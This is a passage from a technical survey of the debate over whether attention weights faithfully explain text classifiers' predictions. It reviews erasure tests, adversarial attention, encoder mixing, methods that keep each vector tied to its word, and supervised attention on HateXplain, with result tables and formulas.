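Here $\hat{\alpha}$ and $\hat{y}$ are the original attention weights and output, and $\hat{y}^{(i)}$ is the output with the alternative weights $\alpha^{(i)}$. The second sum rewards alternatives that also differ from each other. Jain and Wallace set $\epsilon$ to 0.01 for classification, so the probability of a class could change by at most one percentage point. For question answering, which has many more possible outputs, they allowed 0.05. For each text they recorded the largest JSD among the alternatives that stayed within the limit.

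In many texts that value was close to 0.69. The model would have given practically the same output while attending to almost entirely different words. A large top weight made such alternatives only slightly harder to find.

The main exception was a dataset of discharge summaries, where the task is to recognise patients with diabetes. When the model predicted diabetes, shuffling the weights changed the output considerably, and the search found only distributions close to the original. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words indicate diabetes almost conclusively and that the prediction drops when those words get too little attention. When the model predicted no diabetes, very different weights again gave the same output. This is perhaps to be expected, because if the evidence against diabetes is the absence of such words, the model has nothing in particular to attend to, and a map that highlights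 any few words will mislead. Some failures of the second test may therefore come from the task rather than from attention.

Jain and Wallace also caution that the attention module might rarely produce the adversarial weights itself. A text may also contain several adequate reasons for the same prediction, in which case an alternative map could be just as correct as the original. They would prefer a model to highlight all the reasons, but accept that others might be satisfied with one. Wiegreffe and Pinter find the correlation results convincing but object to these experiments with altered weights.

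### Erasing what the model attended to

Serrano and Smith, working independently of Jain and Wallace, tested a weaker claim about attention. They asked whether a weight shows the importance of the vector that the attention layer receives at a position, whatever the encoder has put into that vector, rather than the importance of the word at that position.

Their classifiers sorted questions from Yahoo Answers into ten topics and predicted ratings, on five- or ten-point scales, for reviews from IMDB, Amazon and Yelp. Half of the models were hierarchical attention networks, which use one attention layer to combine words into sentence vectors and another to combine those into a document vector. The others had a single attention layer over all the words. Each type had three versions, with a recurrent encoder that processes the whole sequence, a convolutional encoder that mixes in only the two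 nearest words or sentences on each side, or no encoder. Across the four datasets, this made 24 models, 16 with encoders. All the tests altered only the last attention layer.

To erase an item, Serrano and Smith set its attention weight to zero and divided the remaining weights by their sum, so that they added up to 1 again. Without the division, the combined vector would shrink in a way that never occurred in training. With the simple encoder, erasing "dull" from "The film was dull" this way has the same effect as deleting the word, and the decision flips.

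They first erased the item with the highest weight and, separately, another item chosen at random. In the hierarchical models with a recurrent encoder, where the items are sentences, Serrano and Smith obtained these results, in percent of test documents:

| Dataset | Only the highest weight flips the decision | Only the random weight does | Both do | Neither does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo Answers | 8.7 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 89.6 |
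| IMDB | 12.2 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 84.2 |
| Amazon | 7.6 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 87.1 |
| Yelp | 8.9 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 87.7 |

The highest weight matters more than a random one. In 12.2 percent of IMDB documents, erasing the highest weight flipped the decision and erasing a random weight did not. The reverse happened in 1.4 percent. But erasing the most attended sentence changed the decision in only 9 to 14 percent of documents, although the documents averaged just 4 to 16 sentences.

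A low flip rate does not prove that the erased sentence was irrelevant. Serrano and Smith point out that several sentences in a question may each be enough to show that it is about sport. They therefore also measured how far each erasure moved the class probabilities. Erasing the sentence with the highest weight nearly always had a larger effect than erasing a random one. But even when its weight was 0.4 higher, the difference in effect was often close to zero.

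The next test deals with redundancy by erasing several items. Serrano and Smith removed items in order of attention, from the highest weight down, until the decision changed. If attention ranks importance well, this should take few removals. Ideally, they would have compared the result with the smallest set of items that flips the decision, but finding it means trying every subset, and a text of 100 words has about $10^{30}$ of them. Instead, they checked whether other orders flipped the decision sooner:

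- a random order
- the gradient, meaning how fast the probability of the chosen class rises as an item's attention weight rises
- the gradient multiplied by the attention weight

The final layer of these models is linear apart from its softmax, so the gradient reflects how strongly an item's vector favours the chosen class over the others, like the evidence column in the earlier film review table. Multiplying the gradient by the attention weight gives roughly what the item contributes to the decision. Attention weights leave out the evidence, which may explain why the product often needed the fewest removals.

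More surprisingly, the gradient alone did nearly as well as the product and far better than attention. In 10 of the 16 models with encoders, the gradient order gave a smaller decision-flipping set than the attention order for more than half of the test documents. In all 16, the documents where the gradient order gave the smaller set outnumbered those where the attention order did by at least 1.6 to 1. The attention order usually beat the random order, so attention carries some information about importance.

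The two orders also differed in how they ranked items with more than negligible weight. In most models, the items removed in gradient order before the decision flipped had held about 0.25 less of the total attention than those removed in attention order. The gradient order therefore ranked some influential items with modest attention weights highly. But in 14 of the 24 models, removing only the item with the highest attention weight flipped the decision more often than removing only the item with the highest gradient. An attention map may therefore be a fair guide to the most important item but a poor guide to the set of items behind a decision.

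Many decisions also did not change until a large share of the items was removed. In the single-layer models with recurrent encoders, the items are words, often hundreds of them, so even the best order could require a very long list. Serrano and Smith doubt that anyone could use such a list as an explanation. They conclude that attention "noisily predicts" how important items are overall but fails to explain decisions as an importance ranking.

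### The encoder as the likely cause

Both studies trace much of the problem to the encoder. A BiLSTM can copy information about "dull" into the vectors of all the other words, so it hardly matters which vector the attention layer selects. In this invented example, the weights and the simple encoder's evidence are the same as in the earlier film review, and the last column shows what an encoder that mixes information across words might produce.

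| Word | Attention weight | Evidence, simple encoder | Evidence, mixing encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.04 | 0 | −3.0 |
| film | 0.11 | 0.5 | −3.1 |
| was | 0.04 | 0 | −3.3 |
| dull | 0.81 | −4 | −3.2 |

Both models give a probability of 0.96 that the review is negative. If all the attention moves to "The", the probability drops to 0.5 for the model with the simple encoder, but only to 0.953 for the other model. That smaller drop is within the 0.01 that Jain and Wallace allow, although the JSD between the two attention distributions is 0.61. No choice of weights can take that model's probability outside the range from 0.953 to 0.964, because a weighted average always lies between the lowest and highest values being averaged.

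Serrano and Smith tested this explanation by comparing models with different encoders. Among the single-layer models, decisions flipped after far fewer removals with a convolutional encoder than with a recurrent one, and after even fewer with no encoder. Without an encoder, attention also ranked items about as well as the gradient did, or better.

The flip rates for single items are weaker evidence. In the hierarchical models for IMDB, erasing the top sentence flipped 14 percent of decisions with a recurrent encoder and 41 percent without one. But erasing a random sentence also flipped more decisions without the encoder, about 10 percent compared with 4, so the top sentence was about four times as effective as a random one in both cases. On Yelp and Yahoo Answers, its advantage shrank without the encoder. Decisions seem more fragile in general without an encoder, as Serrano and Smith note,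 and this accounts for some of the faster flips.

Mohankumar and colleagues tested the cause more directly by changing the vectors and keeping the attention mechanism. They measured how alike a text's vectors are by their conicity, the average cosine between each vector and the mean of all of them:

$$\text{conicity}(h_1, \dots, h_n) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \cos(h_t, \bar{h}), \qquad \bar{h} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} h_t$$

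Conicity is 1 if all the vectors point in the same direction. It was between 0.43 and 0.77 for ordinary LSTMs, depending on the dataset, and between 0.02 and 0.30 for vectors with random directions. Mohankumar and colleagues then added conicity, multiplied by a constant, to the training loss. The added term works much like an explanation loss, but it has no target and acts on the vectors instead of the weights. Conicity fell by 71 to 93 percent. Accuracy was mostly similar, with relative changes from a loss of 7.7 percent to a gain of 6.7 percent.

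With more varied vectors, shuffling the attention weights changed the output significantly, and erasing items in order of attention flipped decisions much sooner on several datasets. The weights also became a better guide to which words mattered. Mohankumar and colleagues trained a separate model to extract a small set of words sufficient for the prediction. On SST, these words received 35 percent of the attention in the ordinary LSTM and 62 percent in the modified one, even though the sets extracted for the modified LSTM were shorter. In Yelp reviews, the share of attention on punctuation fell from 29 to 3 percent.

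This is good evidence that similar vectors cause much of the problem, but they do not cause all of it. On the inference dataset, conicity dropped from 0.56 to 0.12, yet the correlation between attention and gradients fell slightly, from 0.58 to 0.51. The diabetes dataset, where Jain and Wallace got their best results for attention, had a fairly high conicity of 0.61 in the ordinary LSTM. The requirements of the task probably matter as well.

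### Limits of the two studies

Serrano and Smith call an item important if it supports the class the model chose. Attention might instead mark whatever influences the output in any direction. In "Great acting, but a dull film", the model may attend to "great" because it is evidence against the final decision. Erasing the word would make the model more confident that the review is negative, so the flip test would count it as unimportant. Serrano and Smith acknowledge this alternative and say it would be harder to test, since there would be no flips to count.

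The outcome can also depend on which test a researcher chooses. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that comprehensiveness and sufficiency can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. If a review calls a film "dull" and "a waste of money", either remark alone might be enough for the model to predict a negative rating. A map that highlights only "waste" then scores well on sufficiency, because that word is enough for the prediction. It scores badly on comprehensiveness, because the model still predicts a negative rating from "dull" when "waste" is removed. Erasing the word with the most attention tests comprehensiveness, so it penalises attention for picking one of several adequate reasons. Shanklin and colleagues argue that researchers have to justify their choice of test by the explanation's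 purpose.

Researchers still use erasure to check attention. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) presents a classifier that predicts which laws apply to a legal case and uses its attention weights over sentences to explain the predictions. As evidence, it reports how the predictions change when the most attended sentences are removed. The results of Serrano and Smith suggest that such a check should also compare attention with another ranking, such as one by gradients. Removing the most attended sentences usually affects predictions more than removing random ones, so a change in the predictions does not show that attention found the sentences that matter most.

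Neither study covers the models that have since become standard. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) notes that the early dispute was largely about encoder models for classification, and whether the findings carry over to transformers is a separate question. Jain and Wallace were also more cautious than their title suggests. They call the ability of attention to explain predictions "at best, questionable", especially with a complex encoder, but think other designs may do better, and they list tying attention weights to human rationales as a promising one. Wallace had already co-authored the 2016 study by Zhang and colleagues, which tried supervised attention and presented it as a way to make a classifier interpretable.

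## The view that attention can explain, depending on the model and the test

Jain and Wallace replaced the attention weights of trained classifiers and found that the output often stayed the same. Wiegreffe and Pinter agree that such replacement weights exist, but argue that attention explains decisions in some classifiers and not in others, so researchers have to test each case. Their own experiments use Jain and Wallace's BiLSTM design and six of the same two-class datasets.

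### Objections to swapping the weights

A classifier computes its attention weights from the encoder's vectors, using parameters learned with the rest of the model. Jain and Wallace bypassed this computation and searched for new weights separately for each text. Wiegreffe and Pinter object that this did not show that a trained model could produce such weights across a whole dataset.

Wiegreffe and Pinter also reject the demand that an explanation be the only one possible. A two-class model reduces an average IMDB review of 179 tokens to a single number. Many sets of weights will give the same number, so it is unsurprising that a search finds some. If people want a plausible reason for a decision, finding a second one does not make the first false. But Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that very different weights for the same prediction would be a problem for people who want to know what the model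 used. They therefore keep the idea of an adversary but test it more strictly. In their slides for the paper, they say that faithful attention must be necessary for the model to perform well, be hard to manipulate, and have weights that remain useful without context from neighbouring words.

### Uniform weights

Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a version of each classifier with equal weights on all words to see whether the task needs attention. The last column of the table comes from a related test by Tutek and Šnajder, who trained similar classifiers with ordinary attention and made the weights equal only after training. All scores are F1.

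| Dataset | F1 with learned attention | F1 when trained with equal weights | Loss of F1 when weights become equal after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | all of it |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.216 |
| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.100 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.028 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.942 | 0.934 | 0.098 |
| AG News | 0.964 | 0.960 | 0.023 |

Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that the two news datasets are poor test cases, since "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". They drop both from the later tests and keep SST as a borderline case.

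The last column suggests that this conclusion is hasty for 20 Newsgroups. A classifier can do almost as well on that dataset without learned attention, but the score of one that has learned to use attention drops by about 0.1 when its attention weights are made equal. That classifier depends on attention even though the task does not require it, and people usually want an explanation of the classifier they have.

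### Variation between training runs

Training starts from random parameters, so two runs give somewhat different models. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight models per dataset from different random seeds and measured how far their attention weights were from the original model's. An adversary's weights are remarkable only if they differ from the original's by more than these do. On SST, changing the seed made surprisingly little difference. For patients without diabetes, ordinary retraining changed the weights a lot, which makes Jain and Wallace's alternatives less impressive for this class.

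This result can also count against attention. If retraining moves the dark part of the map to other words while the prediction stays the same, the map seems a poor guide to why the patient received that prediction. But two training runs produce two models, which may rely on different words, so each map could be right about its own model. Settling this requires knowing whether models with the same predictions must use the same reasoning process, one of the assumptions that Jacovi and Goldberg consider nearly impossible to satisfy.

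### Attention as a guide for a simpler network

The next test checks whether the LSTM's attention weights pick out words that are informative by themselves. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a simple network that processes each word separately, like the averaging encoder, and gave it fixed attention weights from another source. These are its F1 scores:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
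|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversarial LSTM | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple network did better with the original LSTM's weights than with weights it learned itself. On IMDB, it performed as well as the LSTM when it used the LSTM's weights. The adversarial weights come from a model that Wiegreffe and Pinter trained to attend differently. On SST and IMDB, the simple network did much worse with these than with equal weights.

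Anemia is the exception, with 0.932 for the adversarial weights and 0.931 for the original ones. Wiegreffe and Pinter note that most patients in this dataset belong to the positive class and that a few words usually indicate that class. The adversarial model could not easily shift attention away from those words, so its attention stayed closer to the original than on the other datasets.

These scores are good evidence that the LSTM's weights are not arbitrary, but weaker evidence that they are faithful, because the test measures how useful the weights are to another network. Suppose the LSTM attends to the vector at "dull" but uses information in that vector about a website's signature elsewhere in the text. The weight would still help the simple network, which receives only the word "dull" at that position. The weights may also carry some context. The LSTM processes the whole text before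 computing them, so it can give "dull" less weight in "not dull", which the simple network could not do alone.

### A model trained to attend differently

To meet their own objection to swapped weights, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a complete second model. It had to reproduce the original model's predictions on every text while attending to different words. With $a$ for the adversary and $b$ for the original, its loss on each text is:

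$$L = \text{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\,\text{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

The second term works like an explanation loss with its sign reversed, since it rewards distance from a given set of weights. KL divergence has no upper limit, so λ has to be very small to keep this term from outweighing the predictions in the adversary's training.

For each dataset, the table gives the best adversary with an average JSD above 0.4. The last column gives the result at the largest JSD reached for any λ, which was 0.65 on SST and 0.69, practically the maximum, on the other datasets.

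| Dataset | Original F1 | Adversary's F1 | TVD | JSD | F1 at the largest JSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.015 | 0.409 | 0.643 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.942 | 0.017 | 0.481 | 0.872 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.823 | 0.036 | 0.514 | 0.811 |
| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.906 | 0.014 | 0.405 | 0.885 |

A model can attend to almost entirely different words and have its score drop by less than 0.02 on IMDB, but the same change lowers the score by 0.13 on diabetes. Wiegreffe and Pinter also plotted the change in predictions against the change in attention. On most datasets, predictions changed little at first as attention moved away, and they concede that this supports the claim that attention is easy to manipulate. But they call the effect in Jain and Wallace's experiments "a considerable exaggeration", because searching separately for each text found attention weights much further from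 the originals for the same change in predictions. In one IMDB review, that search moved all the attention to a single arbitrary word, while Wiegreffe and Pinter's trained adversary still gave several words more than 0.1 each.

Tutek and Šnajder doubt that this kind of adversary provides much evidence. It has to reproduce the original model's mistakes as well as its correct predictions, so it may learn the same patterns in the data and therefore similar attention. A high JSD is also ambiguous unless we know which words are relevant, because the adversary may attend to other words that also justify the prediction.

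*Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* (Meister, Lazov and colleagues, 2021) compared adversaries that kept the original model's parameters with adversaries trained from scratch. For a BiLSTM on IMDB, both kinds reached a JSD of 0.67, but accuracy was 0.76 with the original parameters and 0.90 when trained from scratch. Meister and colleagues infer that the adversary trained from scratch succeeds by moving information to other positions in the text and attending to it there.

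If so, both camps are partly right. The original classifier's attention weights cannot be changed freely, because its encoder has put the evidence at particular positions. But an encoder can learn to put the evidence at almost any position, so the word at a heavily weighted position may have little to do with the decision. This would also explain why adversarial weights mislead the simple network, which receives only the words themselves at those positions.

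### What Wiegreffe and Pinter concede

Wiegreffe and Pinter do not contest Jain and Wallace's correlation results. They also confirm that adversarial weights exist for some tasks, and they say this should concern anyone who expects attention to provide the one true account of a decision. Their experiments cover only LSTM models on two-class English tasks, and they did not ask people to judge any maps.

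Wiegreffe and Pinter (2020) warn in *Explaining machine learning models for natural language*, a later summary for general readers, that an attention map over words can mislead when the encoder has mixed information from those words.

By then the two sides agreed on this point. Wallace and both of his critics co-wrote *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (Jain, Pinter and colleagues, 2020), which describes such maps as misleading for both BiLSTMs and transformers.

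### Keeping the word in its vector

If mixing in the encoder causes the problem, a designer can try to limit it without any human annotation. Mohankumar and colleagues did this with a training term that makes a text's vectors less alike. They also built a stricter version, which removes from each new LSTM state the component along the sum of the earlier states. This version was less reliable, and accuracy on the CNN question answering task fell from 63 to 54 percent.

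Tutek and Šnajder instead tried to keep each vector close to the word at its position. They tested several ways to do this:

- **Concatenation** appends the word's embedding to the encoder's vector. A residual connection, which adds the embedding instead, gave similar results.
- **Tying** adds a loss on the distance between the encoder's vector $h_t$ and the embedding $e_t$, averaged over the $T$ tokens: $\frac{\delta}{T}\sum_t \|h_t - e_t\|^2$, where $\delta$ sets its strength.
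- **Masked language modelling** hides 15 percent of the words and trains the encoder to predict them along with the class.

For additive attention on IMDB, this is how much F1 (here in percent) each classifier lost when they changed its weights after training:

| Method | F1 | Loss with equal weights | Loss with shuffled weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LSTM | 88.3 | 10.0 | 13.4 |
| Concatenation | 88.3 | 10.2 | 14.0 |
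| Tying | 87.1 | 56.2 | 43.3 |
| Masked language modelling | 87.5 | 22.8 | 26.5 |

Concatenation made almost no difference here, presumably because the encoder's part of the vector could still carry information from the whole text. Tying directly penalises this, and it made the predictions depend far more on the attention weights.

Tutek and Šnajder also computed the probability that the classifier would give to its predicted class if all the attention fell on one word, and averaged it over the words. On AG News, the average was 0.89 for the ordinary LSTM and 0.62 with tying. So in the ordinary model, putting all the attention on almost any word would have led to the same decision, as in the earlier example of a mixing encoder. With tying, most words were close to neutral.

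A large drop in F1 shows that the evidence is concentrated at a few positions, but it doesn't show that the map highlights the right words. The method may also depend on a shallow encoder. In a preliminary test on IMDB, the drop in F1 with tying and equal weights shrank from 56 points with one LSTM layer to 8 with three. Tutek and Šnajder recommend these methods to anyone who interprets attention but call them "by no means foolproof".

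### Scaling each word for the task

Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, leave the encoder as it is and add a score for each word in the vocabulary:

$$c = \sum_i \alpha_i\, s_{x_i} h_i$$

The score $s_{x_i}$ depends only on the word $x_i$, so it is the same in every text. In the simplest version, it is the sum of the word's embedding values, multiplied by a number that the model learns for that word. In tests on five datasets with five encoders, including BERT with an extra attention layer on top, classification stayed about as good as before.

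They then removed words from the text in order of importance until the decision changed. These are averages for additive attention with the simplest version:

| Ranking | Share of words removed, before and after scaling | Decisions flipped by the top word alone, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.44, 0.39 | 8.4%, 7.3% |
| Attention weight × gradient | 0.32, 0.17 | 11.7%, 14.0% |

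The gain is large for attention multiplied by its gradient and small or negative for attention alone. The formula suggests why. A word now affects the decision through the product of its weight and its score, so "dull" can have a small weight and still decide the outcome if its score is large. The gradient with respect to $\alpha_i$ includes the score $s_{x_i}$, but the attention map leaves it out.

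That matters because *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) asks in its subtitle why anyone should use attention when other methods score the input words directly. Chrysostomou and Aletras report that their scaled attention with gradients needed fewer removals than three such methods in 40 of 50 comparisons. However, they applied those methods to classifiers without the scaling. The scaling usually improved the other methods' results too, so part of the advantage may come from the scaling making the classifier's decisions easier to flip.

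### A score for faithfulness

Amini and Kosseim (2022), in *How (Un)Faithful is Attention?*, turned the trained adversary into a single score, AtteFa (attention faithfulness). They replaced KL divergence with JSD, which has a maximum, and divided both distances by their largest possible values. This removes the need to choose λ, so one adversary per classifier is enough:

$$L = \frac{\text{TVD}}{0.5} - \frac{\text{JSD}}{0.693}, \qquad \text{AtteFa} = \min\left(\frac{\text{TVD}/0.5}{\text{JSD}/0.693},\; 1\right)$$

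TVD cannot exceed 0.5 here because the model has a single output. A score near 0 means that attention can move elsewhere with almost no effect on the predictions.

They checked the AtteFa score on artificial reviews of 50 to 100 words, in which one word expressed a sentiment and every other word was "something". The score was 0.82 with a network that processes each word separately and 0.03 with an LSTM. The LSTM adversary reached an F1 of 0.95 even though its attention did not overlap with the original's at all. Since each review had only one informative word, at least one of the two LSTMs must have classified the reviews while attending almost entirely to "something". When every word expressed the sentiment, the score was practically zero for both encoders, because attention could move to an equally informative word.

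On the six real datasets, AtteFa averaged between 0.01 and 0.12 for LSTMs and between 0.19 and 0.44 for the word-by-word network. Amini and Kosseim conclude that attention is not very faithful even in the simpler word-by-word network. This may be too harsh, because AtteFa can be low even when the adversary fails to imitate the classifier. Suppose a confident classifier has equal numbers of positive and negative texts, and the adversary gives every text the same output. The outputs then differ by 0.5 on average, which makes the TVD 0.25 and the AtteFa only 0.5 if the JSD is at its maximum. On IMDB, the word-by-word network scored 0.38, but its adversary's F1 was only 0.16, so the imitation had failed. The comparison between encoders is more informative than the absolute scores. AtteFa also covers only two-class tasks and a single attention head, so it does not yet apply to a model like BERT.

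### Sparse attention

Sparsemax, an alternative to the softmax, picks the attention distribution closest to the raw scores, which often sets many weights to exactly zero. For "The film was dull", with the scores of 0, 1, 0 and 3 from the earlier example, it gives "dull" a weight of 1 and every other word a weight of 0. Such a map is easier to read, and several researchers have proposed sparse attention to make models more interpretable.

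Meister and colleagues tested this on IMDB, SST and 20 Newsgroups with BiLSTMs and small transformers. They compared attention with two gradient measures, one for the importance of the encoder's vectors and the other for the importance of the input words. For IMDB, the average rank correlations (Kendall's τ) were:

| Model | Vectors, softmax | Vectors, sparsemax | Words, softmax | Words, sparsemax |
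|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM | 0.77 | 0.98 | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| Transformer | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.44 |

Sparse attention agreed better with the importance of the vectors but worse with the importance of the words. The high agreement with the vectors is largely expected, because each vector enters the final sum in proportion to its attention weight. The vectors still drew on much of the text. On a scale where 0 means that a single word determines a vector and 1 means that all words influence it equally, the BiLSTM's vectors averaged 0.71 with softmax and 0.72 with sparsemax.

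The results varied somewhat. On SST, sparsemax raised the BiLSTM's correlation with word importance from 0.25 to 0.45, and Meister and colleagues mention a study by Treviso and Martins in which sparsity helped. But highlighting a few positions is not the same as identifying the words that mattered, and a designer who wants to identify those words has to deal with the encoder.

### Which objections survive

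Jain and Wallace's correlation results still hold, though Kendall's τ counts many unimportant words. Serrano and Smith's results also hold. They too altered weights from outside the model, but they did so in the same way for every ranking they compared, so the objection to swapped weights doesn't explain why ranking by gradients usually flipped a decision with fewer removals than ranking by attention.

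The argument from swapped weights is weaker than it first seemed. Finding other weights that give the same output for one text is little evidence about a classifier that would never produce those weights. Experiments with adversarially trained models support a more limited claim, that on tasks such as IMDB two models can make nearly the same predictions with very different attention maps. Neither model's map can show that the words it highlights were needed for the prediction.

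The objection to the encoder is now stronger because both camps accept it and the methods that limit mixing make attention matter more. Those methods push a recurrent encoder towards processing words separately. This reduces accuracy little on film reviews, but could reduce it a great deal where context matters. In Mohankumar and colleagues' tests on CNN question answering, a network without context reached 37 percent accuracy, compared with 63 percent for the LSTM.

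Whether attention explains a decision can depend on the prediction, even within one classifier. For patients with diabetes, neither the trained adversary nor Jain and Wallace's search could easily move attention elsewhere without changing the output. For patients without diabetes, a new random seed was enough to change the attention map.

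## The view that human rationales turn attention into an explanation

Methods such as tying limit how much an encoder mixes information between words, but the model still learns on its own which words to attend to. Other researchers want people to choose those words. They argue that if annotators mark the evidence in each training text, and an explanation loss trains the model to attend to it, the attention map will show reasons that people accept. The model should also learn fewer shortcuts. For example, a film review classifier trained to attend to "dull" should rely less on a website's signature at the end of the review.

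An attention map is plausible if it matches the annotators' marks, but faithful only if the model uses the words it highlights. Some advocates put little weight on tests of faithfulness. *Learning to Explain* (2026) objects that deleting words creates unnatural inputs, that a network can compensate for a missing word through other pathways, and that there is no ground truth to check the scores against. It argues for testing agreement with human rationales instead. But its method trains a separate network on human rationales to learn which attention patterns go with the words people consider important. That network could reproduce the annotators' marks even if the classifier relied on other words, so agreement would not show that the map is faithful.

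### Early attempts

In *Deriving Machine Attention from Human Rationales*, Bao, Chang and colleagues (2018) had already found that human marks are an imperfect target for attention. They wanted to train classifiers of hotel reviews with only 200 labelled examples. As a benchmark, they used "oracle attention" as the target, meaning the attention weights of a classifier trained on many more reviews. Accuracy then averaged 90.0 percent over three tasks (judging a hotel's location, cleanliness and service). With the human marks as the target, it averaged 85.2 percent, hardly better than the 84.9 percent without any target.

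Bao and colleagues trained a network to convert human rationales into attention weights. They did not use the rationales directly because a word is either marked or not, annotators differ in what they mark, and the marks are made without regard to the model's architecture. In one review, the human rationale was "not the cleanest rooms but bed was clean and so was bathroom", but only a few of those words are informative. The network learned the conversion on beer reviews, where labels were plentiful and an existing program could generate the marks.

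On the hotel reviews, the converted marks were about half as far from oracle attention as the raw marks, and accuracy rose to 88.4 percent. Without rationales, a classifier needed 800 to 3,100 labelled reviews to do as well, depending on the task. The marks were worth collecting, since marking rationales only about doubles the cost of annotation, but they were a more useful target for attention after conversion than in their raw form.

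*Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?* shifted the focus from accuracy to explanation. Its network weights each sentence of a film review by the predicted probability that an annotator would mark it. The network was 90.0 percent accurate, compared with 88.5 percent for ordinary attention, a difference of three reviews in a test set of 200. Crowd workers also preferred its highlighted sentences more often than those from ordinary attention. Because the network encodes each sentence separately, each weight refers to one sentence alone, and the usual objection that encoding mixes information from different parts of the text applies only within sentences.

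### HateXplain

Most later work on supervised attention for hate speech uses the dataset from *HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020). They collected 20,148 posts from Twitter and Gab, and three crowd workers labeled each post as hateful, offensive or normal. When most workers found a post hateful or offensive, two or three of them marked the words that justified the label, an average of 5.5 tokens. Mathew and colleagues dropped 919 posts on which all three workers chose different labels.

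Their target is the softmax of the averaged marks, which on its own puts too little weight on the marked tokens. If a post has 23 tokens and everyone marks the same five, those five receive only 43 percent of the weight. Mathew and colleagues therefore added a temperature parameter that concentrates the weight on the marked tokens. For normal posts, the target was uniform attention. The explanation loss was cross-entropy, and they set λ to 100 because that gave the best classification.

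| Model | Macro F1 | IoU F1 | Token F1 | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM, ordinary attention | 0.614 | 0.167 | 0.369 | 0.278 | 0.001 |
| BiLSTM, supervised attention | 0.629 | 0.222 | 0.506 | 0.281 | 0.039 |
| BERT, ordinary attention | 0.674 | 0.130 | 0.497 | 0.447 | 0.057 |
| BERT, supervised attention | 0.687 | 0.120 | 0.411 | 0.424 | 0.160 |

Macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three classes, rose slightly in both models. The BiLSTM's map moved closer to the human marks without becoming clearly more faithful. BERT's map became worse on all four explanation scores. One possible cause is the uniform target for normal posts, which trains the same attention weights to spread out on about 40 percent of the data.

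When LIME rather than attention selected the words, supervised BERT scored better than ordinary BERT on both faithfulness measures, with a comprehensiveness of 0.500 against 0.436. The supervised classifier therefore relied heavily on a few words, but its attention map was not the best way to find them.

HateXplain also provides evidence about shortcuts. Hate speech classifiers often treat the mere mention of a group, such as Muslims or women, as a sign of hate. Mathew and colleagues measured this with AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random toxic post above a random normal one. They computed it for three selections of posts:

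- **Subgroup AUC** uses only posts that mention the group.
- **BPSN AUC** compares normal posts that mention the group with toxic posts that do not. A low score indicates false alarms about the group.
- **BNSP AUC** compares toxic posts that mention the group with normal posts that do not. A low score indicates missed attacks on the group.

They then combined the scores of ten groups with a power mean, which gives extra weight to the groups with the lowest scores:

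$$M = \left(\frac{1}{10}\sum_{s=1}^{10} \text{AUC}_s^{-5}\right)^{-1/5}$$

With supervised attention, BERT's subgroup score rose from 0.762 to 0.807, its BPSN score from 0.709 to 0.745 and its BNSP score from 0.757 to 0.763. These gains are the best support in these experiments for the claim about shortcuts. The BiLSTM's results were less consistent, since its BPSN score fell from 0.662 to 0.636.

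### Supervised Rational Attention

Eilertsen and colleagues got much closer agreement with annotators on the same dataset. Their method, Supervised Rational Attention, uses squared error to train head 7 of layer 8 in BERT-base to match a raw mask of the tokens that at least half of the annotators marked. The loss excludes padding, the filler that brings all posts to the same length. Eilertsen and colleagues set λ to 10 and averaged the results over five random seeds.

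IoU F1 reached 0.539, compared with 0.222 for the best earlier model, the supervised BiLSTM. Macro F1 was 0.682, slightly above plain BERT's 0.674. Annotators had marked about 94 percent of the tokens that the model highlighted, but the model missed roughly four in ten of the tokens they had marked.

The improvement depends on the score used. IoU F1 requires a cut-off between highlighted and other tokens, while the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC) covers every possible cut-off. The new model's AUPRC was 0.753, below plain BERT's 0.778 and the supervised BiLSTM's 0.841.

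A cleaner test of the loss is to vary λ while keeping the head and code the same. The correlation in the table is between the attention weights and the human mask.

| λ | Macro F1 | IoU F1 | Correlation | Subgroup AUC | BPSN AUC | BNSP AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.671 | 0.019 | −0.084 | 0.717 | 0.717 | 0.817 |
| 0.05 | 0.670 | 0.397 | 0.475 | 0.714 | 0.719 | 0.821 |
| 10 | 0.683 | 0.537 | 0.624 | 0.712 | 0.721 | 0.819 |
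| 100 | 0.694 | 0.572 | 0.649 | 0.716 | 0.719 | 0.820 |

The loss clearly brings this head's attention closer to the human marks, and even a very small λ achieves most of the effect.

The fairness scores in the table also give little reason to think that human rationales removed a shortcut. In the main comparison with the published scores for plain BERT, Supervised Rational Attention scores worse on subgroup AUC (0.714 against 0.762), slightly better on BPSN (0.718 against 0.709) and much better on BNSP (0.835 against 0.757). Eilertsen and colleagues describe this as a trade-off and credit the supervision with helping the model recognise attacks on protected groups. But their own model without supervision had nearly the same scores, so most of the difference from plain BERT, in both directions, must come from something else in the training or evaluation.

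### Agreement improved more clearly than faithfulness

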